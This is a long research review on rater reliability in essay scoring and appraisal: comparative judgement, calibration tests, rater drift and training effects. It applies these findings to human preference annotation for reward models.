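Educational researchers have extensively tested comparisons, which they call comparative judgement. Judges repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a score for each essay. The judges don't have to compare every pair. If A leads C by 1.5 logits and B leads C by 0.5, A's estimated lead over B is 1 logit. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes how British researchers have used the method since the 1990s to check whether different exam boards apply the same standard.

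The usual measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently the combined judgments separate better essays from worse ones. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and .90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons are generally enough, though they recommended aiming for .80 instead of .70.

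One small experiment directly tested whether training helps people compare texts. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, recruited 14 students who had never rated children's writing. They randomly assigned six to compare texts after training, six to compare texts without training, and two to score texts. The texts were 183 descriptions of a school by Belgian primary pupils. The training was a half-hour group session in which the judges discussed the criteria and practised on a few texts. The untrained judges got the same criteria in writing.

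| | Trained judges | Untrained judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability with about 15 comparisons per text | .82 | .79 |
| Comparisons per text needed for .70 | 9 | 10 |
| Correlation with the scores of the two other raters | .87 | .81 |

Training made little difference to reliability. The gap in the last row is larger, but the trained judges had practised on the same sample texts that the two other raters used as their scale, so they may simply have picked up the same standard. With six judges in each group, one unusual judge could also account for much of the gap. The training lasted half an hour, which is short compared with the frame-of-reference programmes, so a longer course might have done more.

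The children's texts were also short and on a familiar subject, and expertise seems to matter more when the material is difficult. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) describes an experiment by Davies and colleagues in which mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared explanations of mathematical proof. The non-mathematicians failed to produce a reliable ranking, and their scores agreed only modestly with the mathematicians' scores. This result is probably more relevant than the one from the children's texts for annotators who compare answers to specialist questions.

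A reliability of .80 also describes a score that combines many judgments, whereas preference annotators usually label a pair once. A rough calculation, using the standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of judgments, suggests that both of Bouwer's groups would have reached only about .2 with one comparison per text. Most of their choices could still have been right, because even a correct choice shows little about where a text ranks among 183. A reward model also learns from many labels, so some of the random error averages out. But a reliability of .80 in an educational study doesn't measure how often a single preference label is right.

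### Does comparing improve the judgment itself?

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) tested whether people judge better when they see two essays side by side. The study used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, and 17 other examiners had separately given every essay a mark. For each pair, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of the 17 had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner.

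These artificial comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones did. The advantage of comparative judgement over ordinary marking therefore seems to come from combining many judgements and removing differences in severity between examiners, and a testing organisation can also do both with marks. In this study, comparing essays took about as much examiner time as marking each essay three times, but predicted other results only about as well as marking each essay twice.

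A later comparison was even less favourable. Research Matters' *Editorial* (2022) describes four studies in which Tim Gill found that choices reconstructed from marks predicted other results better than real choices did. The sample was small, and marks may simply predict other marks better than choices do.

Developers therefore shouldn't assume that an annotator's choice between two answers is more accurate than the same annotator's scores for them. Choosing is faster, though. An examiner took about 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and an estimated 7 minutes to mark one. If annotators work at similar relative speeds, a developer could collect several choices in place of each pair of scores on the same budget.

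### When reliability is too good to be true

Some studies report much higher reliability than Bouwer and colleagues found. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and found a reliability of .97. Their software chose new pairs based on earlier results, so that judges compared essays that seemed fairly close in quality.

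Bramley objected that this kind of pairing inflates the reliability figure. Even if all the essays in a set are equally good, some will win their first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs these winners mostly with each other, and the losers mostly with other losers. Because it rarely tests winners against losers, the model can place the two groups far apart, and the reliability formula counts the gap as a real difference in quality.

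Benton and Gallacher's English essays provide a good test of the objection, because separate groups of examiners had judged them with adaptive and with random pairing. The reported reliability was .97 with adaptive pairing and .72 with random. If the first figure were right, the adaptive scores should have predicted the students' other results better, but they predicted them slightly worse. An AI company that uses earlier labels to decide which answers to compare next could overestimate reliability in the same way, and would be safer checking its annotators on a set of random pairs.

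### What still influences experienced judges

Chambers and Cunningham tested whether features that should not count influence examiners' judgments. Ten experienced examiners ranked physical education exam papers in groups of four, and the researchers treated each ranking as a set of comparisons. Forty of the papers had two versions that deserved the same mark. The two versions differed in only one of four features, with ten papers for each feature, and each examiner saw only one version of a paper.

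When the researchers deleted answers that were wrong anyway, the papers dropped by about one logit, or roughly five marks out of 60. A paper that would otherwise have had an even chance against another would win only about 26% of the time. Clearer handwriting raised papers by almost as much, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Correcting spelling and grammar or tidying up crossed-out text made little difference. With only ten papers for each feature, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

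If preference annotators react to missing answers in the same way, they will prefer a chatbot answer that invents a date to one that leaves the date out, even when the guidelines treat both as equally unhelpful. A reward model trained on such choices could then train the chatbot to guess. This is an inference, because nobody in the experiment compared chatbot answers. A developer could easily test it by deleting false statements from some answers and checking whether the edited answers lose more often.

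Judges also pay attention to different things. Chambers and Cunningham review studies in which judges explained their choices between essays. As a group, the judges covered all the important qualities, but individual judges emphasised different ones, and not every decision took all of them into account. A single preference label therefore reflects only what one annotator noticed, while a score combined from many judges reflects the range of qualities they considered.

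### Ties, strength of preference and separate scores

A rater who must choose one of two answers has no middle category to overuse, so centrality can't occur. In the experiment with the children's texts, the scores that the two students gave were closer to the middle of their scale than the scores calculated from comparisons were. Centrality can return if annotators can call a tie, because each annotator has to decide how small a difference must be to count as one.

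Let $d$ be A's lead over B, and let $c$ be the lead an annotator needs to see before choosing. One simple extension of the Bradley-Terry model is

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - c)}} \qquad P(\text{choose } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d + c}}$$

with a tie in all other cases. Suppose $d$ is 0.5. An annotator with a $c$ of 0.3 chooses A 55% of the time, chooses B 31% of the time and calls a tie 14% of the time. For an annotator with a $c$ of 1, the figures are 38%, 18% and 44%. The two see the same difference in quality, but if the developer throws out ties, the second annotator loses about three times as many labels on pairs like this and has less influence on the reward model.

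Severity still cancels here, because $c$ applies to the difference between the answers. Severity matters again if the form includes an option like "both are bad", because the annotator must then judge the answers against an absolute standard.

Scales for strength of preference create a similar problem at the other end. One annotator may say "much better" when the lead is one point, while another waits until it is two. An annotator who avoids strong statements may mark every answer as only slightly better, even when the worse answer is dangerous. Removing the tie option, as on the eight-point scale that Lambert describes, doesn't prevent this, because the annotator can still use the two middle points.

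Thurstone also thought that a direct comparison can exaggerate differences, just as a tall person looks taller next to a short one. That wouldn't change which answer the annotator picks, but it could lead them to choose "much better" instead of "slightly better". Developers avoid most of these problems when they keep only which answer was preferred, but they then lose any real information about how strong the preference was.

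If annotators score each answer separately, all the effects known from essay scoring can return. An annotator's severity or leniency still cancels out when a developer compares two of their scores, but only if the ends of the scale don't cut off either score. Suppose two answers deserve a 6 and a 7 out of 7, and the annotator is one point too lenient. Both get a 7, so the difference between them is lost.

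When different people score the two answers, as sometimes happened in the Polish project PLLuM, differences in their severity don't cancel out. Benton and Gallacher avoided this by building each artificial comparison from two marks by the same examiner, and an annotation team can avoid it by giving both answers to one person.

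## Does passing a calibration test predict later accuracy, and how long does it last?

Comparing two answers cancels out a rater's severity, but it doesn't help an annotator who can't spot factual errors. Calibration tests are meant to catch such annotators before they start work. Some testing organisations have found that essay scorers who do well on these tests generally score accurately afterwards. But short tests often pass or fail the wrong people, and a rater who deserved to pass may judge differently a month later.

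### Do good test results predict good scoring?

In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score essays from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), ETS's admissions test for graduate schools. They scored 75 essays as a calibration test, then another 100 as if they were scoring the exam. The correct scores were already settled. Raters who did better on the calibration test also scored the later essays more accurately. Longer tests predicted accuracy better, but even a ten-essay test predicted it reasonably well.

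A ten-essay test also put 87% of raters on the same side of the pass mark as the full 75 essays did. This figure doesn't show how well the short test predicts later scoring, because it only compares one test with another. High agreement is also easier to reach when most raters pass. If 80% of raters passed the long test, passing everyone untested would match its results 80% of the time.

Ricker-Pedley also tried failing anyone who gave a badly wrong score. This rule predicted later accuracy better, but in short tests it led to much worse decisions about who should pass. That is probably because a single odd essay can make a good rater fail, and a careless rater can pass if the test happens not to include one.

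The link was much weaker in a real scoring operation. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analysed the work of 1,329 raters who scored short written answers from American schoolchildren on a scale from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to match the experts on at least 7 of 10 answers in one of two sets, with no score in that set two points off. During live scoring, the raters repeatedly scored answers that experts had already scored, without knowing which ones. They gave 644,670 such scores, which differed from the experts' scores by about 0.15 points on average.

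Raters who scored ten percentage points higher on the qualifying test later gave live scores that were at most about 0.01 points closer to the experts' scores. Raters who passed despite giving a score that was two points off were later 0.02 points further from the experts than the other raters. Scoring experience, level of education and a current teaching job made no difference.

The qualifying test may still have been useful. People who failed it never scored, so the data can't show how badly they would have done. Excluding them also narrows the range of test scores, which can make the test look less predictive than it is. The raters who passed also differed very little in accuracy. Only about 3% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between raters, compared with 22% from differences between the answers, so no test of raters could have predicted much of it.

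Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found signs of the same filtering. New raters became more accurate on average as they gained experience, though at different rates. An extra training session with a mentor raised accuracy on calibration essays by about six percent, but had a smaller effect on the essays used to monitor live scoring. Choi and Wolfe suggest this may be because raters who fail calibration don't go on to score, so the monitoring results leave out many of the people whom extra training would help most.

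### Half an hour of practice

In *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) recruited 48 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, none of whom had substantial experience of grading. They scored 20 essays from 1 to 6 and saw the correct score after each one. This exercise was both their training and their test, and it took 32 minutes on average. They got three points for each exact match and one point for each score that was off by one. They needed 38 points to pass, for example from ten exact matches and eight scores that were off by one.

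Eighteen people passed. Fourteen of them then scored 100 more essays on the same topic without feedback, all within 30 hours of the training. Attali compared them with 16 raters who had been scoring for at least nine months.

| | New raters | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with reference scores | .77 | .88 |
| Spread of raters' average scores (standard deviation) | 0.23 | 0.30 |
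| Share of variation due to raters' severity | 5% | 10% |
| Share of variation left unexplained | 34% | 27% |

The new raters were less accurate, but this comparison slightly favored the experienced raters because the reference scores were averages of their own scores. In two fairer comparisons, the two groups' scores were equally good at predicting how students did on a second essay and on a test of reading and verbal reasoning. The new raters' scores also depended less on essay length, which is surprising because length is easy for an inexperienced rater to rely on.

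Among the 14 new raters, points on the test correlated .73 with later accuracy. The median correlation with the reference scores was .74 for the seven raters with the fewest points and .82 for the seven with the most. This link is far stronger than the one Palermo found, but it comes from 14 people who did all their scoring within two days.

The experiment can't separate what people learned in half an hour from what the 18 who passed could already do, because no untrained group scored the same 100 essays. Attali thinks the feedback taught people where one score ends and the next begins. No essay received more than three different scores from the new raters, far fewer than most papers got from Diederich's untrained readers, but Diederich had more readers, used a longer scale, and didn't screen out the weaker readers. The experiment is good evidence that a short test with feedback can find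 useful raters in an unselected crowd, though the test rejected most of the people who took it.

### How much can 20 items show?

Suppose a company asks annotators to judge 20 pairs of answers and requires 16 matches with the reference labels, which is the 80% pass mark that several annotation projects use. Let $p$ be the chance that an annotator matches the reference label on any one pair. If all pairs are equally hard, the chance of passing is

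$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

The sum adds up the chances of getting exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches.

| True rate of matching the reference | Pass with 16 of 20 | Pass with 16 of 20, one retake allowed | Pass with 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 42% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 86% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

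The short test keeps out most of the very weak annotators, but it is bad at distinguishing those who truly match the reference 80% of the time from those who match it 70% of the time. More than a third of the 80% group fail, and about a quarter of the 70% group pass. Telling these groups apart matters more than keeping out the very weak, because far more applicants will be mediocre than very weak.

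A retake makes this worse if it is scored separately, so it is better to add the two results together. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 32, only 11% of annotators who are right 70% of the time pass, compared with 42% when each gets two separate attempts at 20 pairs. In the scoring operation that Palermo studied, raters had two attempts at ten items. By the same calculation, someone who was right only 60% of the time would have a 62% chance of getting at least 7 of 10 in at least one of the two sets, ignoring the extra rule about badly wrong scores.

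How well a pass predicts later accuracy also depends on who applied. Say 100 people take the 20-item test, of whom 40 truly match the reference 60% of the time, 40 match it 70% of the time and 20 match it 80% of the time. About 24 will pass, and nearly half of these will come from the two weaker groups. Everyone who passed scored at least 80% on the test, but on new pairs they will match the reference only about 74% of the time. This drop can occur just because some of them were lucky on the test, though a manager might blame it on carelessness or on the training wearing off.

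Attali (2019), in *Rater Certification Tests*, argues that such tests should be expected to have fairly low reliability, and supports this with data. One reason is that they are short. Another is probably that test-takers have just had the same training, so the differences the test has to detect are small.

Even skilled annotators may often fail the test when the pairs are close in quality. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about summaries 73% of the time, and an annotator who matched the reference labels at that rate would pass the 20-item test only about a third of the time. Companies can avoid this by testing people on clear pairs, but then they learn little about how those people will judge unclear ones.

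It isn't obvious how to choose a pass mark such as 80%. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments*, a paper on scoring teachers' lessons, argues that programmes have worked on measuring and correcting raters without first defining how accurate a rater needs to be. The same criticism seems to apply to annotation. The right pass mark for reward model annotators would depend on how much harm a wrong label does and how much it costs to replace an annotator.

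### Annotators who agree with each other but not with experts

A qualification test can also select for the wrong thing. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang and colleagues tested this with people who rated machine-written summaries. They gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers a qualification task, followed by a longer task that tested whether they could keep up the quality. Only 12 passed both.

The 12 workers agreed strongly with one another and with workers from CloudResearch, a service that vets people on the same site. But on a subset of the summaries, their judgments matched experts' judgments less closely than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. The researchers concluded that the workers needed more training in judging correctness.

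Suppose nine of ten applicants judge summaries by how smoothly they read, and the tenth checks them against the original article. A company that keeps the applicants who agree most with the others will reject the only one who checks the facts. Comparing applicants' answers with expert labels helps only if the test includes summaries that read smoothly but are wrong.

The experiment is several years old and used workers from an open crowdsourcing site, so its figures are a poor guide to how many of today's professional annotators would pass. The difficulty it found still matters to any company that judges annotators mainly by their agreement with colleagues.

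### How long calibration lasts

Many testing programmes make raters pass a short calibration test before every shift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, investigated whether this was necessary. They had 46 experienced raters each score up to 630 essays written for one of two types of prompt. The effect of calibration on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring, so Wendler and colleagues concluded that testing GRE raters less often was unlikely to make them less accurate.

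Three days is a short time, and these raters already knew the exam well. The mix of strong and weak essays may have differed from live scoring, and accuracy may have depended on the type of prompt. The experiment supports dropping daily tests for experienced raters, but it gives no reason to think one test is enough for a newcomer on a six-week project.

Time away from the work seems to matter more. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that GRE raters were less accurate in live scoring after a longer gap between sessions. They relate this to how people forget knowledge and skills they aren't using. Another possible explanation is that raters who take long breaks are less committed to the job, which a study of ordinary work records can't easily rule out.

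The two GRE results are compatible because raters who score essays three days in a row keep practising the standard, while raters who are away for three weeks don't. If preference annotators are similar, it matters more to retest people returning from another project than to retest everyone every morning. This is an inference from essay scoring, and working on another project could reduce accuracy more than a simple break would if that project's guidelines were different.

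The benefit of frame-of-reference training lasted at least a day in Cesare and Dickinson's study, where students did their final ratings the day after training. That is a short delay for an annotation project, and much shorter than the gap for a manager who trains in January and writes appraisals in December.

### How much do raters drift?

Raters' severity can also change while they are working every day. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, analysed seven days of scoring by 16 raters, who between them marked writing by 8,285 primary school pupils. Ten of the 16 were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

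Raters can also change in ways other than severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, examined scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for university credit. Some raters became more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used particular points on the scale. For example, a rater might start to avoid the top score while otherwise judging much as before.

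The evidence on whether raters shift together is mixed. Palermo found that raters as a group were about as accurate after weeks of work as on their first day, although individuals varied considerably from day to day. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) also found no significant overall drift among raters of England's 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds, but individual raters were unstable.

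An earlier report on the same exam, *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), gives the size of the small shifts that did occur. On the shorter of two writing tasks, experienced markers started 0.4 of a mark too severe and new markers 0.9. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become about a quarter of a mark more lenient and new markers about half a mark. This is drift by the usual definition, but it made the markers more accurate. They knew which scripts were checks and that they could lose their jobs over them, so they may have been more careful than usual.

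Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, divided the scoring of an essay in California's Golden State Examination into five successive periods. Raters drifted towards average severity over these periods. They may have been learning from their colleagues, but some of the movement could also be chance, as in Cushing Weigle's study.

Drift over several years may also be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed relatively stable between administrations, while scoring of short answers in English became slightly more severe. For English essays, raters became slightly more severe on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' final results by less than one point on scales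 spanning 432 to 582 points. However, opposite shifts can cancel out in a total score and still distort the separate scores a school would use to judge, for example, how well its students organised an essay.

Classroom observers have done much worse. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) studied ratings of 458 middle school teachers over nearly two years. The observers' severity changed a great deal in their first days of work and kept changing throughout the study, and the differences between them grew. Even so, these trends explained only a modest part of the variation in scores, compared with lasting differences between observers and errors on particular lessons.

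It is unclear why classroom observers drift apart in their scoring when many essay scorers don't. One possible reason is that a lesson is harder to compare with an example. An essay scorer can reread an anchor paper, and a scoring leader can point to a sentence. Preference annotation looks more like essay scoring because the text stays on the screen, but most annotators have no anchor papers.

In several of these studies, raters changed most in the first days, or at least had the most to learn then. Attali cites a 2011 study by Lim in which some novices were unusually severe, lenient or inconsistent at first but became more typical over the following months. A company that uses its annotators' first labels as the baseline for measuring drift could therefore mistake learning for decline. For the same reason, it seems sensible to discard more of the early batches, as Lambert says buyers of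 preference data expect to do.

### Can feedback bring raters back?

Hoskens and Wilson planned to compare raters who received feedback on their severity during scoring with raters who received none. They sent the information to table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to the raters. The comparison failed, and the researchers blamed contamination among the table leaders. Presumably, some leaders shared what they had learned with raters who were not supposed to receive feedback.

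More recent evidence suggests that feedback during scoring can help, at least with beginners. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments in which newly trained raters got immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. Some read an explanation of the correct score, and others saw a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds of feedback made raters more accurate than no feedback, and the form worked at least as well as the explanation.

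The method is cheap enough for everyday use because it doesn't need a panel of experts. The scoring system picks some responses, a few raters score and comment on them as part of their normal work, and everyone else who gets those responses then sees a summary of the scores and comments. An annotation company could easily copy this, but it would need to include some labels from experts. Otherwise, if the first few raters have picked up a bad habit, the others will learn it from the feedback.

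Neither of Attali's experiments tested whether feedback reverses drift, since the raters had only just started. Attali noted in the 2016 paper that earlier attempts to tell raters about their own severity, consistency and biases over longer periods had mixed results. The evidence therefore better supports using frequent feedback to help new raters learn than using it to correct drift in experienced raters.

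### Why agreement can't detect shared drift

If every rater on a team becomes more severe by the same amount $D$, two raters with severities $S_1$ and $S_2$ will score a work of quality $q$ as

$$x_1 = q - S_1 - D \qquad\qquad x_2 = q - S_2 - D$$

and the gap between them is

$$x_1 - x_2 = S_2 - S_1$$

Both raters now give lower scores than they used to, but they differ by exactly as much as before, so comparing them with each other doesn't reveal the shared change. The many-facet Rasch model won't detect it either if analysts fit the model to each week separately and set the average rater's severity to zero every time.

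Severity doesn't affect a choice between two answers, so the shared drift that matters in preference annotation is a change in what people value. In the earlier example, Answer A was more accurate and Answer B had better style, and a rater preferred A if accuracy made up more than 0.6 of the total weight. Suppose ten annotators all give accuracy a weight of 0.7 in the first week but, after reading hundreds of fluent answers, only 0.5 by the fourth. Their agreement on this pair is 100% in both weeks, even though they have all switched from A to B.

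To notice this, a company has to compare the annotators with something that stays the same. One way is to have them score old work again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) develops measures that compare new scores with the original scores for the same responses. An annotation company could do the same by mixing pairs from the first week into later batches. It should also include some pairs with expert reference labels, because the annotators may have been wrong in the first week and right in the fourth.

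Weekly checks against hidden reference pairs work better for a team than for one person. An annotator whose true rate of matching the reference stays at 80% will still match 14 or fewer of 20 hidden pairs about one week in five, by chance. A supervisor who acts on every bad week will retrain many people whose accuracy hasn't changed. With 30 annotators and 600 different hidden pairs, chance moves the team's average by only a percentage point or two, so a shared shift of five points would be fairly easy to see.

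The reference labels also have to be updated when the guidelines change. OpenAI changed its annotators' priorities for the final evaluations, and an annotator who followed the new instructions would have seemed to drift if checked against the old labels.

### Drift in annotation and the rater-state hypothesis

Few measurements come from preference annotation itself. Stiennon and colleagues found that preferences stayed steady over time, which is reassuring, but they only checked preferences between human-written summaries and a model's. If the two kinds were about the same length, this check might miss a change such as a growing preference for longer summaries.

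Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that within a single sitting, annotators' labels for hate speech and offensive language depended partly on when a tweet appeared in the sequence. The cause might be tiredness, growing familiarity with the material, or comparison with earlier tweets. These annotators judged one tweet at a time, so the effect might be smaller when annotators compare responses.

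Time of day may also have a small effect. Palermo's evening raters were about 0.012 points further from the experts than the day raters, perhaps because some were tired after another job or because their shorter shifts gave them less practice.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests two ways the work could stress preference annotators enough to change which answers they prefer. They might label violent or abusive material one week and still feel the strain when they rank chatbot answers for the same contractor the next, or the ranking work might itself expose them to upsetting material.

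The paper's central argument is about averages. A reward model doesn't learn what annotators prefer in their normal state, but the average over all the states they were in while labelling. Say that rested annotators prefer a useful answer to a merely comforting one 70% of the time, exhausted annotators prefer it 45% of the time, and annotators are exhausted for 40% of the labels. The reward model then sees the useful answer win

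$$0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.60$$

of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this reduces the useful answer's lead from 0.85 logits to 0.41. More labels collected under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

This is still an untested hypothesis, and the paper acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less direct evidence about people who rank answers. There is some reason to think that a rater's state can matter even after good training. Certified classroom observers who attended regular calibration meetings still gave more favourable ratings when they were in a better mood. But when a rater compares two answers, a good mood could raise the rater's opinion of both, so the effect could cancel out.

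The paper states five testable predictions with expected effect sizes, and notes which tests need companies' private data. It also outlines a pilot study to check whether publicly available chatbots are quick to offer strong emotional validation. Finding that style would be weak evidence about its cause, because rested annotators may like warm answers too. A more direct test would have the same annotators judge matched sets of pairs, in random order, before and after a stressful batch, while another group did an ordinary batch in between. A company could run this test in a week if it recorded who gave each label and what that person had been working on.

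## Does training make raters more accurate or only more alike?

Hidden reference pairs can reveal that a team of annotators has drifted, but only if the reference labels are right. Most of the evidence that training works also depends on correct reference scores. The appraisal experiments counted raters as more accurate when their scores were closer to those a few experts had set. If those experts shared a mistake, a good training programme would have taught it to all the raters.

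Suppose a manager in a video deserves a 4 for leadership, but the experts are too impressed by a confident manner and set the reference score at 5. Three untrained raters give a 3, a 4 and a 5. On average, their scores are 1 point from the reference score and 0.67 from the score the manager deserves. After training, all three give a 5. Their scores now match the reference exactly, but their average distance from the deserved score has risen from 0.67 to 1 point. Researchers would report a perfect result, because they can only measure the distance from the reference.

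### Three graduate students and two videos

In 1988 the psychologists Sulsky and Balzer criticized the reference scores that appraisal researchers call "true scores". Researchers defined them differently from one experiment to the next, the experts who supplied them did not always agree, and the methods for producing them didn't match the definitions. A true score is supposed to be the score a performance deserves, but in practice it is the expert panel's opinion.

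At least four experiments on frame-of-reference training, including Gorman and Rentsch's study of raters' schemas, used the same two videos. They show real executives at an assessment centre, where candidates act out work situations in front of trained observers. Each executive plays a sales manager meeting a subordinate. The expert panel was three graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology, who had trained as assessors and had three years' experience on average. They separately rated each video from 1 to 5, then met and agreed on one set of scores.

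The panel gave the weaker manager 2.7 for analysis, decisiveness, leadership and confrontation, and 3.5 for interpersonal sensitivity. The four identical scores could be accurate or could come from halo. Thorndike's army ratings raised the same doubt, but here the scores in doubt are the standard used to judge other raters.

Researchers who use these scores have a reasonable defence. The panel followed a procedure outlined by Sulsky and Balzer, and the research team had picked videos in which good and bad behaviour was easy to see. The panel also put the two managers in the same order as assessors at the original centre, who had rated one above average and the other below. It is therefore fairly safe to say which manager did better, but much less clear that the weaker one deserved a 2.7 for decisiveness rather than, say, a 3.2, so findings about order deserve more trust than findings about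 distance.

An employer could defend the training on the more basic ground that an organisation can decide what each score means, as with essay scores, so training succeeds if it brings raters closer to that standard. This defence works when the panel speaks for the organisation that will use the ratings, but the three graduate students did not speak for any organisation.

Some researchers have tried to evaluate training without reference scores. In 2001 Lievens found that assessors with frame-of-reference training distinguished better between qualities and gave more reliable ratings than assessors with control training. But reliability is a form of agreement, so raters who make the same mistake can be very reliable.

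The four video experiments offer a little evidence against the idea that training only makes raters more alike. Among their 471 students, trained raters' scores varied only slightly less than the control group's. If training worked mainly by making raters agree, it should have reduced the variation more. This doesn't show that the trained raters' scores were accurate.

### Fast agreement about essays

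In 1984 Davida Charney, a scholar of writing, raised a sharper version of this worry about holistic scoring, in which a scorer reads an essay quickly and gives it one overall mark. *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* reports Charney's argument that such scoring has to be quick and superficial to be reliable. Testing organisations get agreement through speed, monitoring and pressure from other scorers. Charney listed tiredness, private criteria and even a thoughtful response to the essay as threats to that agreement.

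Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, sets out the charge that hasty readers give too much credit for correct spelling and grammar and too little for voice and creativity. If this is right, scorers agree because they all look at whatever is easiest to agree on.

The history of holistic scoring makes the charge plausible, because a method designed to produce reliable scores could easily sacrifice something else. According to Huot, in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study*, English teachers had protested against writing tests that contained no writing, but measurement specialists developed holistic scoring. These specialists had struggled for decades with disagreement between essay scorers, and they designed the method to make scores reliable.

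Huot had nevertheless defended holistic scoring against Charney. Gardiner describes a 1993 study in which Huot analysed what scorers said they were thinking as they read. Experienced scorers were much more likely than novices to withhold judgment until they had finished the essay, while novices made up their strategies as they went along. Wolfe found something similar in 1997. Scorers who agreed well with others tended to decide later in the essay, while weaker scorers decided earlier and more often.

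These studies compared people who already differed in experience or skill, so they can't show that training taught anyone to wait before judging. Scorers who jump to conclusions may simply not last in the job. In Vaughan's 1991 study, similar training had not made scorers read alike. They paid attention to different features, including some that weren't in the guidelines, such as handwriting.

Experiments in which researchers alter the essays give better evidence about what sways scorers. In a 1984 experiment of this kind, Rafoth and Rubin told scorers to ignore mechanical errors, but the errors still lowered the scores. Gardiner put altered essays into a real scoring session for a test that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass to get a degree. Some of the altered essays had most of their errors in the first half, and others had most in the second. Scorers who formed a good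 or bad impression from the first half rarely changed it after reading the rest.

This is closer to Charney's view than to Huot's, and it shows how scorers can agree because they share a weakness. Two scorers who lose patience in the first paragraph will give the same low mark to an essay that improves later. But Gardiner's scorers did better with portfolios of three pieces by the same student. They weighed each piece and averaged the quality fairly accurately, so hasty judgment may depend on the task as much as on the training.

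The education researcher Pamela Moss went further in a 1994 article that asked whether there can be validity without reliability. She proposed that, alongside ordinary scoring, people who know the students could read several pieces of their work and argue about what it shows, supporting their interpretations with evidence and inviting others to challenge them. They would treat disagreement as a reason to look at the work again, and nobody would need to train it away in advance. Moss also thought that insisting on agreement silences the teachers who know the students best.

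Samuel Messick, another measurement specialist, objected that agreement still matters whenever a score is used to draw a general conclusion about a person. If a student passes with one group of readers but would have failed with another, the result reflects the readers as much as the student. Messick also thought there was too little evidence that richer assessments measure writing ability better.

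An annotation company couldn't debate all of 50,000 pairs, but it could debate the few hundred reference pairs it uses to train and test annotators, where a mistake does the most harm because every annotator learns it. Experts would label these pairs separately, write down their reasons and answer objections, and the company would record the pairs on which they never agreed. This borrows Moss's idea for a purpose she didn't discuss, and nobody seems to have tested whether it produces better labels.

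### Bias or a different point of view?

Appraisal researchers have measured how much raters differ, but they disagree about what the results mean. Many companies have several people rate the same employee. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2010) describes rater-specific effects, which are variation that one person's ratings share with each other but not with anyone else's. In 1998 Mount and colleagues estimated that these effects made up 72% of the variance in ratings. In 2000 Scullen, Mount and Goff estimated an average of 58% across two large samples.

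If 58% of the variance is specific to individual raters, raters can have at most 42% in common, so two people's ratings of the same employee should correlate at no more than about .42. If the figure is 72%, the limit is about .28.

Psychologists have called this effect halo error, logical error, correlational bias and illusory halo, among other things. Most of these names imply that the rater is wrong, but the statistics don't show that, because they only separate what raters share from what they don't. A manager who sees the monthly sales figures and a colleague who sees how someone behaves in meetings could both report accurately and still disagree. Raters could also agree and be wrong. Analysts usually treat the shared part as true performance, but it would include any prejudice that all the raters had in common.

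If different viewpoints explain the disagreement, people in the same position should agree with one another more than with those in other positions. A manager's subordinates, for instance, should share a view of how the manager treats people, and the manager's own supervisor should lack that view. Hoffman and colleagues argue that such differences between supervisors, peers and subordinates are real. A company that trained all three groups to give the same ratings would lose the information in those differences.

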